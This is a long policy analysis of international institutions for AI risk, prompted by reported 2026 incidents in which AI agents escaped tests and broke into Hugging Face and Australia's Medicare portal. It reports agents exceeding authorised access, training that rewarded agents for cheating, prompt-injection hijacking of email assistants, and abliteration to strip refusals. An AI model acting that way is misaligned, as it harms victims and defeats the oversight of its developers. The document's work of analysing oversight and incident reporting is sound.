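Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was attacked by OpenAI's agents, drew a less alarming lesson from the attack than Bengio did. He asked for stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents. According to dpa-AFX, he considers unequal access to powerful AI the biggest risk. Attackers may have more of it than defenders, and a few companies and countries may have more than all the others. He therefore argued for open-source models, and he objected to "anthropomorphic framing and sci-fi imagery" in accounts of such incidents. Hugging Face's business is sharing open models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it is the only one of the three companies to have defended itself against such an attack.

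Governments also disagreed about the remedy. In *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, 尚 and 谭 (2026) write that the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, asked for common rules within the UN and a global governance mechanism. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must keep control of AI, but wanted each state to decide how. The United States opposed a global regulator, and China called for cross-border cooperation.

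The meeting produced no international agreement, as RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reported. The Security Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States, can veto them.

### What the Paris signatories promised

The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which the Government of the Netherlands titles the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), distinguishes "dangerous misuse", including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from risks that arise from growing autonomy or misalignment, including loss of control. About fifty leaders, executives and researchers discussed the text on 9 November at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France.

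The signatories commit to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Their promise to support independent evaluators is weaker. It applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and must be consistent with existing practices, so a company could refuse an evaluator and still claim to have complied.

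Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control, including during training and internal use". This covers unreleased models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but it can't cover copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. The signatories recognise the importance of addressing a related problem, abliteration, which means altering a model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, but go no further.

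A shutdown mechanism would probably not have made much difference in July, because OpenAI mainly failed to notice what its agents were doing, rather than to stop them. The Paris text uses softer language on monitoring. In it, developers "recognize the importance" of monitoring models' emerging capabilities in real time but do not firmly commit to doing so.

The signatories are similarly cautious about incidents. They commit in general terms to information sharing, reporting and early warning, but only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents". They give no deadline and do not define a serious incident. The information could pass between companies, between governments, or between companies and governments, so OpenAI could warn another developer about a break-in without warning the country where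 it happened.

The Paris text proposes no new institution and contains no capability thresholds. The signatories see value only in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". This is a step back from the Call, whose leaders had asked UN members to explore an institution with three named functions. The Paris text goes further on legal responsibility, because policy makers recognise that the law should clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

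Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc also notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. The objection is accurate, since the text has no penalties or deadlines either. In the text's defence, its signatories claimed only to "lay the necessary foundations for safe adoption". A stricter text might also have lost the most relevant companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations, both signed, as did Hugging Face.

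### Why the Paris lists differ

The Dutch government lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies. She does not include Japan, Sierra Leone or the United Kingdom, but she does include Sakana AI.

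The missing states most likely signed too late to be included. Stanciuc's article appeared several hours after the Dutch list, but it links to a page the French presidency had posted the evening before, and some signatures may have arrived after that. Timing does not so easily explain why Sakana AI is absent from the Dutch list. Stanciuc calls it a "participating" company, so it may have joined the meeting without signing, or the Dutch government may have left it out by mistake. The Dutch list is safer to cite because it comes from a signatory and is explicitly a list of who signed.

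Five of the nine states on the Dutch list had also signed the Call. The other four, France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bring the number of countries supporting at least one of the two texts to 24. Australia signed the Call but is not on the Paris list, despite its experience with the Medicare portal. Macron announced that everyone at the meeting had made commitments, but not everyone signed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

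| Date in 2026 | Text or event | Main risks cited | What it asks for | Binding force | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July | UN panel's preliminary report | Agents that violate instructions, criminal use, unequal access and others | Investment in states' own capacity | None, advisory | Military uses, which are outside the panel's remit |
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Systems that evade test safeguards, exploit vulnerabilities and gain unauthorised access | Testing, shared incident reports, exploring an institution | None | United States, China, Britain, France |
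| September | Guterres's response | AI advancing faster than oversight, killer robots | The institution described in the Call, responsible pacing | None | Not applicable |
| 23 September | Security Council briefings | Misuse, loss of control, concentration of power | Testing standards, incident reporting, licences, narrow agreements | None, no agreement reached | Not applicable |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Misuse, growing autonomy and misalignment | Common evaluation, shutdown mechanisms, incident sharing | Voluntary, no penalties | United States, China, Google, Meta |

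Britain could take up the subject next. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that AI would be at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, neither of which signed the Call or the Paris text.

### Which premises the texts contain

In the table below, "stated" means that a text makes the claim explicitly, and "assumed" means that the text doesn't make the claim but its requests depend on it. The UN panel column covers the main findings that UN News reported.

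| Premise | UN panel, July | The Call | Bengio's speech | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Stated | Stated | Stated | Assumed |
| Exposure | Not a main finding | Assumed | Omitted | Omitted |
| Control | Stated | Stated, but without saying who directed the systems | Stated | Stated as a risk |
| Spillover | Not a main finding | Assumed | Stated | Stated |
| Institution | Not a main finding | Assumed, as something to explore | Omitted, though he asks for agreements | Left open |
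| Time | Stated by Guterres | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Separates misuse from unauthorised action? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Exposure gets the least attention, although there is strong evidence for it in at least one area, open-source software with few maintainers. The Call, Bengio's speech and the Paris text contain no request for faster repairs to such software and do not mention prompt injection. All three focus on how companies develop and test models, which would do little to protect a hospital that runs outdated software or a firm whose email assistant follows a hidden instruction.

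The spillover premise needs both an incident and an argument that states cannot deal with it alone, and neither the Call nor the Paris text contains both. The Call describes the break-ins but never claims that harm crosses borders. The Paris text states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, but it mentions no incident. The Medicare break-in would have been an obvious example for either, but it was not yet public when the Call appeared. It had been public for almost seven weeks by the time of the Paris meeting.

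None of the texts explains why a new institution would work better than national agencies and existing networks. This gap matters less for the Call, because a government can agree to explore an institution without being convinced that it needs one. News reports that describe the Call as a demand for a global regulator therefore overstate what it asks for.

The Call is also the only one of the four texts that does not separate misuse from unauthorised action. If a criminal's agent and an agent that had escaped from a developer's test each broke into the surveyors' network through their upload form, both would have exploited a vulnerability and gained unauthorised access. The leaders' insistence that AI remain under "human direction, oversight and control" suggests that they had the escaped agent in mind, but the criminal's agent would be under human direction throughout. Shared incident reports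 could help with both cases if they recorded who or what directed the agent.

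## What an international institution could do about each risk

The Call suggests three functions for a new institution: setting standards, enabling verification and convening states. Others would add incident reporting, common evaluation or licences. Some of these six functions require little more than a list of contacts and a few trusted engineers, while others require a legal right to inspect companies. A government might therefore reasonably want one and refuse another.

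### Reporting and shared testing

After an AI agent breaks into a network, the agent's developer can see what it did, the victim can see what happened to its own machines, and the police may learn who was behind it, but usually nobody has all of this information. The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) argues that governments and researchers have concentrated on testing what models can do and neglected reports of what attackers do with them. The Forum is building a network to combine what developers, security companies and international organisations observe. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, contributed to the paper and asks for common terms, structured reports and trusted channels that protect investigations and personal data.

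Such a system might have handled the Medicare break-in as follows. OpenAI would have reported to a US authority within 72 hours of discovering what its agent did. The authority would have sent the report to the institution, whose staff would have forwarded it to the Australian contact the same day. Australian responders would then have checked it against the portal's records.

Missing reports are much harder to detect. If OpenAI had kept quiet and a journalist had found out a year later, a regulator with power over the company could have fined it, but the institution could only have publicly named it or complained to the US government. International reporting therefore depends on national laws that make reporting compulsory. The institution would mainly pass warnings between countries, which those laws do badly.

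Reporting by developers also does little about a criminal who runs an open-weight model on rented machines. The developer never sees what the criminal asks the model, so it has nothing to report. The Paris Peace Forum observes that malicious use is moving towards such models. As that happens, reports from victims will matter more.

Under common evaluation, institutes in several countries would run the same tests and publish the results in the same form. Developers would supply the model, including a version with its safeguards switched off, and a second institute could repeat some of the tests. AISI, Irregular and OpenAI all tested GPT-6 Astra, but on different tasks, so governments have no common scale for comparing it with a Chinese or French model. Shared results would also help countries that can't afford their own institute.

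If a developer refuses access or supplies a weaker version of its model, the institutes can publish that fact. They can do more only where national law makes access a condition of selling the model. The institutes must also keep replacing their common tests. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test, and two models have already beaten it.

### Standards, inspection and licences

A technical standard turns a general promise into requirements an engineer can follow. For tests of cyber agents, it could require separate credentials for each test, no route to the internet, and a named person with the authority and duty to stop a test after an alarm. OpenAI's tests in the summer of 2026 fell short on all three. A standard could also require suppliers to deliver products like the surveyors' email assistant with automatic sending switched off.

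Companies, governments and independent researchers would write the standard together, and auditors would check who follows it. A company that broke it could lose its certificate. Losing it would matter only if customers, insurers or regulators require one, and a criminal group has no use for a certificate. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also usually takes about three years to produce a standard, and the agents will probably be very different by then.

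Verification goes further because the inspector doesn't have to rely on the company's account. An inspector could examine how a developer isolates its tests, plant a decoy password and see whether any agent uses it, or read a random sample of agents' records. Wijk and colleagues learned a lot from such records in six days, but OpenAI set the terms, which should not be allowed in an inspection meant to check whether a company has kept a promise. An institution that found a breach would report it to member states, and the developer's home government would have to act.

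Inspectors would find it harder to show that a company has no secret project. Training a frontier model requires a very large number of specialised chips, which inspectors could count. Running a finished model takes far fewer, so counting chips would not reveal every stolen or downloaded copy.

Licensing would let an authority refuse permission for an AI system before it does any harm. Bengio's proposal would cover training as well as release, but neither it nor Aguirre's requires an international body to issue the licences. Aviation has common international rules, but each state certifies its own aircraft and airlines, and the UN's aviation agency audits the states. A similar system for AI would leave enforcement to national governments, which have courts and police.

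The main difficulty is deciding what a licence would certify. An aircraft maker can test a wing by loading it until it breaks, but no test can yet show that an agent will always follow instructions, so for now a licence could certify only that a developer has taken specified precautions. That would still be useful, because an examiner checking those precautions might have asked who was monitoring OpenAI's research model.

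People can also evade licence conditions. A licence might require a developer to check who its customers are, but the Paris Peace Forum describes brokers who create large numbers of fraudulent accounts and resell access to mainstream models.

### Calling governments together

Emergency consultation means governments talk before they react. If an AI agent from an American test broke into a foreign hospital's computers, that country's government could ask the US government whether it knew of the attack, and the US government could ask American developers. Technical staff would compare records, and ministers would join if the staff couldn't settle who was responsible. A government that ignored a request to consult would break its promise, but the others could do little except draw their own conclusions.

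The UN Security Council already has the authority to meet about threats to peace. *Aware but Unwired*, a report by the Center on International Cooperation published by New York University in September 2026, argues that the Council lacks the means to deal with AI and identifies five gaps. The Council has no regular access to technical expertise on AI risks, doesn't consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries, and struggles to establish who is responsible for an incident. It also hasn't worked out when an AI-related danger counts as a threat to peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter, and it must make that finding before it can impose binding measures. Finally, it lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work.

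The report concentrates on armed conflict, but the gaps in expertise and attribution would matter just as much after a company's agent escaped. It advises the Security Council to use its existing tools better, for example through recurring briefings, because the permanent members don't agree enough to create a new subsidiary body. That advice seems right for the Council, which would in any case be a poor place to first report a break-in, since a formal meeting could turn a technical question into an accusation.

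### Where each function helps

| Function | Misuse | Software flaws | Hijacked agents | Unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Warns other targets, but does not stop someone running an open-weight model | Shows which flaws attackers are using, but repairs nothing | Spreads news of an attack method, if the victim notices it | Helps most, because victims may not notice the break-in themselves |
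| Common evaluation | Shows what attackers may soon be able to do | Does little, because it tests models rather than other software | Compares resistance, but attackers adapt | Measures how often agents attempt a break-in, though perhaps only in tests |
| Technical standards | Do little, because criminals ignore them | Can improve updates, but do not supply maintainers | Help a good deal by limiting permissions | Help a good deal by isolating and monitoring tests |
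| Verification | Can check a company's customer controls, but not private copies | Does little | Does little, because too many firms use agents | Helps with the few companies that train frontier models |
| Licensing | Can restrict new releases, but not copies already downloaded | Does little | Does little unless it also covers ordinary business products | Can require precautions before training |
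| Emergency consultation | Can stop one state wrongly blaming another for a criminal's attack | Can speed up warnings about a flaw under attack in many countries | Does little in most cases | Can identify and stop an agent that is still running |

The case for an international institution is strongest for unauthorised action by AI agents. Few companies train frontier models, those companies know things that victims don't, and the country where a company is based may care too little about foreign victims. All six of the institution's functions could help.

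The case for an international institution is weakest for software flaws. An international fund for maintainers would probably do more for curl or the surveyors' upload form than any function in the table, but it would need donors rather than inspectors. Hijacked agents fall in between. Better product standards would help many users, but sending inspectors to every firm with an email assistant would be absurd.

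### What the precedents offer

Supporters of a strong institution often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty declare their nuclear material to the agency. Its inspectors then measure the material and compare the result with the declaration. If a state breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council.

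An international AI institution could borrow the IAEA's separation between the party that makes a declaration and the party that checks it, but not its method of accounting for material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and if a thief takes that much, 8 kilograms are missing. Someone who copies a model's trained parameters leaves the original in place and can then easily make a thousand more copies. An inspector could therefore confirm that a company still has its model without learning who else has it.

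In the nuclear system, the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections only at facilities they choose to offer. If an AI agency gave the leading AI powers the same privilege, it would have the least access in the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based.

The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which states adopted five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, is a better precedent than more famous nuclear agreements. It requires a government to warn other countries, directly or through the IAEA, of an accident whose radiation could cross the border and affect their safety. A similar duty for AI incidents would not require anyone to count copies of a model, but governments would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they have to report it.

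Once the warning has arrived, countries could investigate the incident the way they investigate plane crashes. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft can send representatives. The investigation aims to prevent another accident, and courts deal with blame separately. Under such rules, Australia would have led the Medicare investigation, with American officials taking part and OpenAI's engineers advising them. Australia could have asked for the agent's full records instead of relying on what OpenAI chose to send.

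But everyone notices when an airliner crashes, whereas Australia did not notice the Medicare break-in. Aviation investigators also have flight recorders that survive the crash. AI investigators would need rules for preserving records and, where it is safe, a copy of the model to question, which Wijk and colleagues did not have.

Cyber incident-response networks are the fastest of the precedents. Members of one network, FIRST, know whom to call, and they mark messages with a colour that shows how widely the recipient may share them. They can pass on a warning about an agent before anyone has established its motive. But these networks rely on trust, and no response team can force a developer to disclose an incident it wants to hide. Trust can also break down between countries. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members, which cut off contacts that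 could be valuable in a crisis.

The closest existing model for common evaluation is the network of government AI institutes that nine countries and the European Union formed in November 2024. Its members have tested models together, including AI agents on cyber tasks. A larger institution could use their technical staff and shared methods, but it would have to arrange its own access to models, because the members' access depends mostly on agreements with companies. China was not among the network's founders, so Chinese developers and officials may be reluctant to accept its results.

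A sensible design would combine the early-notification duty from nuclear safety with the response networks' contacts, and apply aviation's rules to serious cases. The body would be much smaller than the IAEA. It would do little about secret training projects, but it could start with incidents that have already happened.

### What the Astra rating would have triggered

OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra shows how hard a duty to convene states would be to carry out. Suppose the institution in the Call had already existed and its members had promised to meet whenever a model crossed such a threshold.

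Governments would first have had to agree on which announcement should trigger a meeting. If they had met after OpenAI's first warning, on 7 August, they would have had up to 25 days before the company confirmed the rating on 1 September, but OpenAI might still have concluded that the model was below the threshold. Waiting for the confirmation would have given them a firmer basis but much less time, since OpenAI released the model that month.

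For a useful discussion, the United States would have had to give other governments evidence of what kinds of systems the model could attack, how independently it worked and which safeguards the public version would have. They would not have needed the exploits, and OpenAI would have been right to withhold them from governments that run their own cyber operations.

The states could then have discussed whether the makers of the affected browser and operating system had fixed the flaws, which foreign hospitals and utilities should get early access for defence, and whom to contact if an agent escaped. They could also have asked OpenAI to delay the release. But a duty to convene gives nobody the power to order a delay, so the decision would have stayed with OpenAI and, if it chose to intervene, the US government.

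Nobody would have had a clear right to check the rating. AISI and Irregular both tested Astra, but in cooperation with OpenAI. A duty based on a company's own rating would also reward lenient ratings, because a developer that honestly rated its model Critical would face an intergovernmental meeting, while a competitor with a laxer scale would not.

A common test would be a fairer trigger for meetings, but the date would depend heavily on which test states chose. If they had agreed to meet whenever a model completed The Last Ones, they would have met in April about Claude Mythos Preview. If they had chosen Zero Energy, they would have met only in December, three months after OpenAI's own rating. Using The Last Ones, the easier test, might lead states to meet about models that can attack only weak networks, while waiting for a model to complete Zero Energy could delay the meeting until it is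 too late.

The best rule would probably be for a company's first serious warning to trigger independent testing, with a meeting held when the results arrive or after a fixed number of days, whichever comes first. The testing could be quick if a suitable range already existed. At Astra's median time of 42.6 hours, eleven runs on Zero Energy would take about 20 days one after another, and less in parallel. They would also be cheap, at a median of $429 each. Two or three institutes could therefore repeat some of the runs, which would be more convincing to a sceptical government than findings from a single British agency.

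### The American objection and China's position

President Donald Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His administration calls AI superintelligence, or SI. In the same remarks, he said AI had "some bad elements" and "we have to watch it".

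An international regulator could be slow, and governments with no frontier developers would have little to lose from strict rules. Rival states might also use inspections to learn American companies' secrets. These are strong reasons against letting an international body license models, and fairly strong ones against giving it wide inspection powers.

The American objection to global regulation is a much weaker reason against reporting, common tests or emergency contacts, because none of these lets a foreign official stop an American company from training or releasing a model. The United States is discussing testing methods and incident warnings with China, so it evidently doesn't regard all such cooperation as global regulation. Its objection therefore limits what an international institution could do but doesn't rule one out. But an institution that the United States refused to join would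 struggle to examine unreleased American models, whatever its other members agreed.

China is more open to international arrangements, at least in principle. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Chinese officials described direct talks with Washington as an "important pathway" for advancing AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that President Xi Jinping told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

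China might still refuse to accept inspectors at its own developers. Licences that restricted open-weight releases would be especially costly for Chinese companies, and Beijing might also see international chip counts as an extension of American export controls. China would be more likely to accept an offer that included shared test methods and help with defence than one that began with inspections.

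### Shared secrets and voluntary promises

Security specialists worry that a central store of vulnerability reports would become a target. Anthropic alone has reported thousands of open-source flaws with no known patch. A spy who stole full details of those flaws from an international database could attack systems worldwide. Member governments might also misuse the data, as the WannaCry case suggests. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report new flaws to the industry ministry within two days.

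An international institution should limit the vulnerability details it collects, so that a leak would be less useful to attackers. A warning that an agent has broken into a particular organisation rarely needs to explain an unpatched flaw. The finder can send those details only to the software's maintainer and give the institution a digital fingerprint of the report. The case for wider warnings is stronger once attackers are already using the flaw, because secrecy then mostly keeps the information from defenders. Some risk would remain, since even a list of recent victims shows where defences are weak, and the institution should hold such a list only if it can protect it.

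Another complaint is that voluntary texts such as the Call and the Paris declaration have no penalties. Whether this matters depends on what the signatories promise to do. Response teams share warnings voluntarily because they expect useful warnings in return. A developer gets no such benefit from isolating its tests, so it has more reason to skimp on isolation.

Public pressure can help for a while. OpenAI warned New South Wales much faster than it had warned Services Australia, although the law had not changed. That was encouraging, but it came after a scandal and a parliamentary inquiry, and a less prominent company might not face the same pressure. Voluntary texts are therefore a reasonable way to agree on definitions and try out reporting, but national law should follow for isolation and monitoring.

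### The US–China dialogue as a rival design

The United States and China are already trying a smaller arrangement without a permanent institution. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for warnings about incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as expecting the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". In an opinion article for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri similarly suggests that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system.

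The Chinese and US governments have held at least one meeting on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. The two countries' leaders later announced the dialogue as a new arrangement, which has caused some confusion. In October, a reporter asked when the new dialogue would first meet, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson referred the question to another department, according to the news site Wallstreetcn.

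The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in November that both sides had confirmed the next meeting for the 27th. Neither government appears to have published an account of it by early December, so only September's meeting can be counted with confidence.

The design has the same speed and legal reach as any agreement between these two governments. A direct channel could also stop either government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack by the other, which is probably the most dangerous misunderstanding of this kind.

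So far the channel is mostly a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements do not specify who would staff it, which incidents would count or what should happen after a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who compared the channel to Cold War crisis contacts in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and warned that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could still misread a technical accident as an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, expects cooperation to begin with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

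Rivalry between the United States and China could also interrupt their talks. The talks began within the countries' trade negotiations. Days before the leaders met in Shenzhen in November, Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI technology. Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Beijing promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the summit, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

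Bessent did report one agreement from Shenzhen, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two-country design is therefore no closer to verification than the voluntary texts are.

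The dialogue between Washington and Beijing also leaves out other countries. Even if the channel had existed in June, nothing announced so far would have required either government to warn Australia about the Medicare break-in. The dialogue is a good substitute for a global institution when the danger is a misunderstanding between the two governments, but it would help a victim in a third country only if one of them chose to pass on a warning.

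## Whether the evidence justifies haste

Most proposed international institutions for AI have not been created, and some governments may be content to wait until they know more. The case for haste depends on the premise that waiting would do more harm than acting on incomplete evidence.

### Why the evidence comes late

The UN panel's "evidence dilemma" arises because good evidence arrives slowly. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

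Evidence from real incidents is slow to come out. The Australian government released its documents on the Medicare break-in five months after the event, so a legislator who waited for them would have learned about agents as they were in June.

Tests are faster, but they go out of date and can mislead. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns in its preliminary report that a model may have memorised the answers to a published test, or may recognise that it is being tested and hold back. More and more tests are also so easy that they cannot distinguish a very capable model from a better one. A government that waited a year could therefore have more results but not more reliable ones. The panel still considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Its suggestions include harder tests that change over time, research into models' internal workings and monitoring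 after release.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a lack of evidence can itself be a reason to regulate, if the rules help people identify and study the risks. They list 15 regulatory goals of this kind. Their point applies well to incident reports, because a government that doesn't require them may take a long time to learn of enough incidents to justify requiring them.

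They are responding partly to Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who want risks to meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Both sides could accept a duty to report incidents, since it commits a government to fairly little, while still disagreeing about licences.

### Severe risks and urgent ones

A risk is severe if the harm would be great, and urgent if delay makes the harm more likely or harder to prevent. Suppose a surveying firm's office stands on land that floods about once in 500 years. A flood would ruin the firm, but a wall built next summer would protect it almost as well as one built now. A pipe dripping onto the file server would do much less damage, but the firm has to move the server today.

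Losing control of a very capable AI system could be a catastrophe, but governments can't decide what to do this year from that alone. Anyone arguing for urgency has to identify something that would be lost through delay. One example is the chance to test an open-weight model before release. Another is evidence, because companies retire models and may not keep their agents' records.

Governments can hurry to prepare, or to bind companies and each other with enforceable duties. Preparation includes naming contacts, agreeing on definitions, training testers and drafting legal texts. Weaker evidence can justify preparation, because a government can abandon it with little loss. The leaders' Call suggests exploring an institution, which is preparation, whereas Bengio's proposed licences would be binding. A reporting duty binds companies but also helps governments prepare, because it produces evidence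 for later decisions.

### How fast institutions form

AI systems keep improving while governments prepare. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first report on 1 July 2026, about 10 months after the General Assembly resolution that founded it, which is dated 26 August 2025 in the panel's press release. AISI first estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months, and later revised this to 4.7 months. Over 10 months, that length would grow about 2.4-fold at the earlier rate (2^(10/8)) and about 4.4-fold at the later one (2^(10/4.7)).

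The IAEA took much longer. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency in December 1953, and its statute came into force in July 1957, about 43 months later.

| Process | Time taken | Growth if task length doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel's brief on Hugging Face, from OpenAI's announcement of its role | 2 months | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold |
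| UN panel, from founding resolution to first report | 10 months | 2.4-fold | 4.4-fold |
| IAEA, from proposal to statute in force | 43 months | 41-fold | 570-fold |

The starting and finishing points are debatable. UN members had already agreed to create a scientific panel in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. Counting from then gives 21 months, with 6-fold growth at the slower rate and 22-fold at the faster one. The July report was only preliminary, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) expects to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the IAEA inspects most countries, came into force only in 1970.

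Small errors in the doubling time have large effects over 43 months, so the 43-month figures are not forecasts. AISI estimates a doubling time of 4.7 months, but this varies from 4.1 to 5.0 depending on which models are included. That range gives 4.0-fold to 5.4-fold growth over 10 months, which is precise enough to be useful, but about 390-fold to 1,400-fold growth over 43 months.

A 570-fold increase would take Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 16 minutes to about 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. AISI's present tasks are too short to confirm a horizon that long. Growth might slow long before then if developers run short of computing power, data or money. It could also be faster, since Claude Mythos Preview has already exceeded both of AISI's trends.

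Agents that can complete longer tasks also don't necessarily do more damage. An agent that can work for only a few minutes may do great harm if it finds an administrator password in a text file, while one that can work for days may fail against a well-defended network. Damage depends on how many people attack, what they want and how well their victims defend themselves, none of which AISI's doubling times measure.

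The comparison does, however, support creating an institution before anyone needs it. The UN panel could publish its Hugging Face brief within two months because it already had members and a mandate. After Chernobyl, governments quickly negotiated the early-notification convention through the IAEA, which had already existed for 29 years.

### The damage so far

Confirmed damage from AI agents is still modest, which is a good reason to doubt that disaster is imminent. The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins did limited harm. The WannaCry ransomware caused far more disruption in 2017 without AI agents.

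Attacks by people using AI have begun to reach more important targets. *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Switzerland has confirmed its first five cyberattacks involving AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure. But a successful attack on an infrastructure operator can be anything from a stolen staff list to a power cut, so the number of successes is a poor measure of harm. *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the Commission took some services offline to contain an attack but had no evidence of a data breach.

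Attackers are also leaving more of the work to AI. *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, by Kumari, describes the first case Google has observed in which an attacker's AI system found and exploited vulnerabilities without human intervention. The system compared software before and after security patches to work out what the patches had fixed. Google found the system on an exposed server, whose operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

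According to an FBI advisory quoted in Human Events' *Google says Russian AI bots carried out first fully automatic cyberattack*, attackers have been running a wider campaign since at least August 2026, using ARTEX, one of the agent frameworks Google identified, against organisations in finance, energy, healthcare and other sectors. The list of targets shows how widely attackers are using such tools, but not how much damage they have done.

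*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks since January 2023 in which attackers used AI or credible evidence suggests they did. There were 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. The database classes 146 of the 289 as confirmed, and in 25 the AI ran the attack on its own. Only 57 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers.

These are counts of reports, so they partly measure how closely people are looking. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that they could not tell how much AI had changed the frequency of attacks, and that apparent increases might reflect better detection. AI reportedly did some of the attack work itself in 45% of the 2026 cases, up from 16% in 2025 and none in 2024, and closer attention explains this rise less easily. A real change in how attackers use AI seems likely, although journalists and security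 companies may prefer to write about such cases.

A lack of major damage so far is also weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it was lost on the tenth. At 95% confidence, nine straight successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%. The comparison has limits, because a clean record isn't evidence of a coming disaster either. But Challenger's engineers had specific safety warnings, and the 2026 break-ins are similar warnings about AI agents.

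### Who supplies the evidence

Much of the evidence for haste comes from companies with money at stake. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, developers design most of the safety evaluations of their own models, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which undergo rigorous independent assessment. It acknowledges that its own September brief draws partly on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face. The brief also uses the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, whose scope OpenAI set.

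A company can benefit from making its models sound dangerous. Calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is powerful, which may impress customers and investors, and fear of attacks helps sell AI for defence. Stenberg criticised the excitement about Mythos on similar grounds.

But companies can also benefit from making risks sound small. Casper and colleagues note that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries delayed regulation for years by insisting on more evidence. They also cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Even the article by Bommasani and colleagues did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had industry ties. A later note disclosed that some authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them.

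Conflicts of interest are therefore a reason to check claims on both sides, but they do not by themselves favour waiting. Disclosures that harm the company making them deserve more trust. OpenAI's warning to Australia led to a parliamentary inquiry and the prospect of a law with penalties, and its admission that training had rewarded agents for cheating reflected badly on the company.

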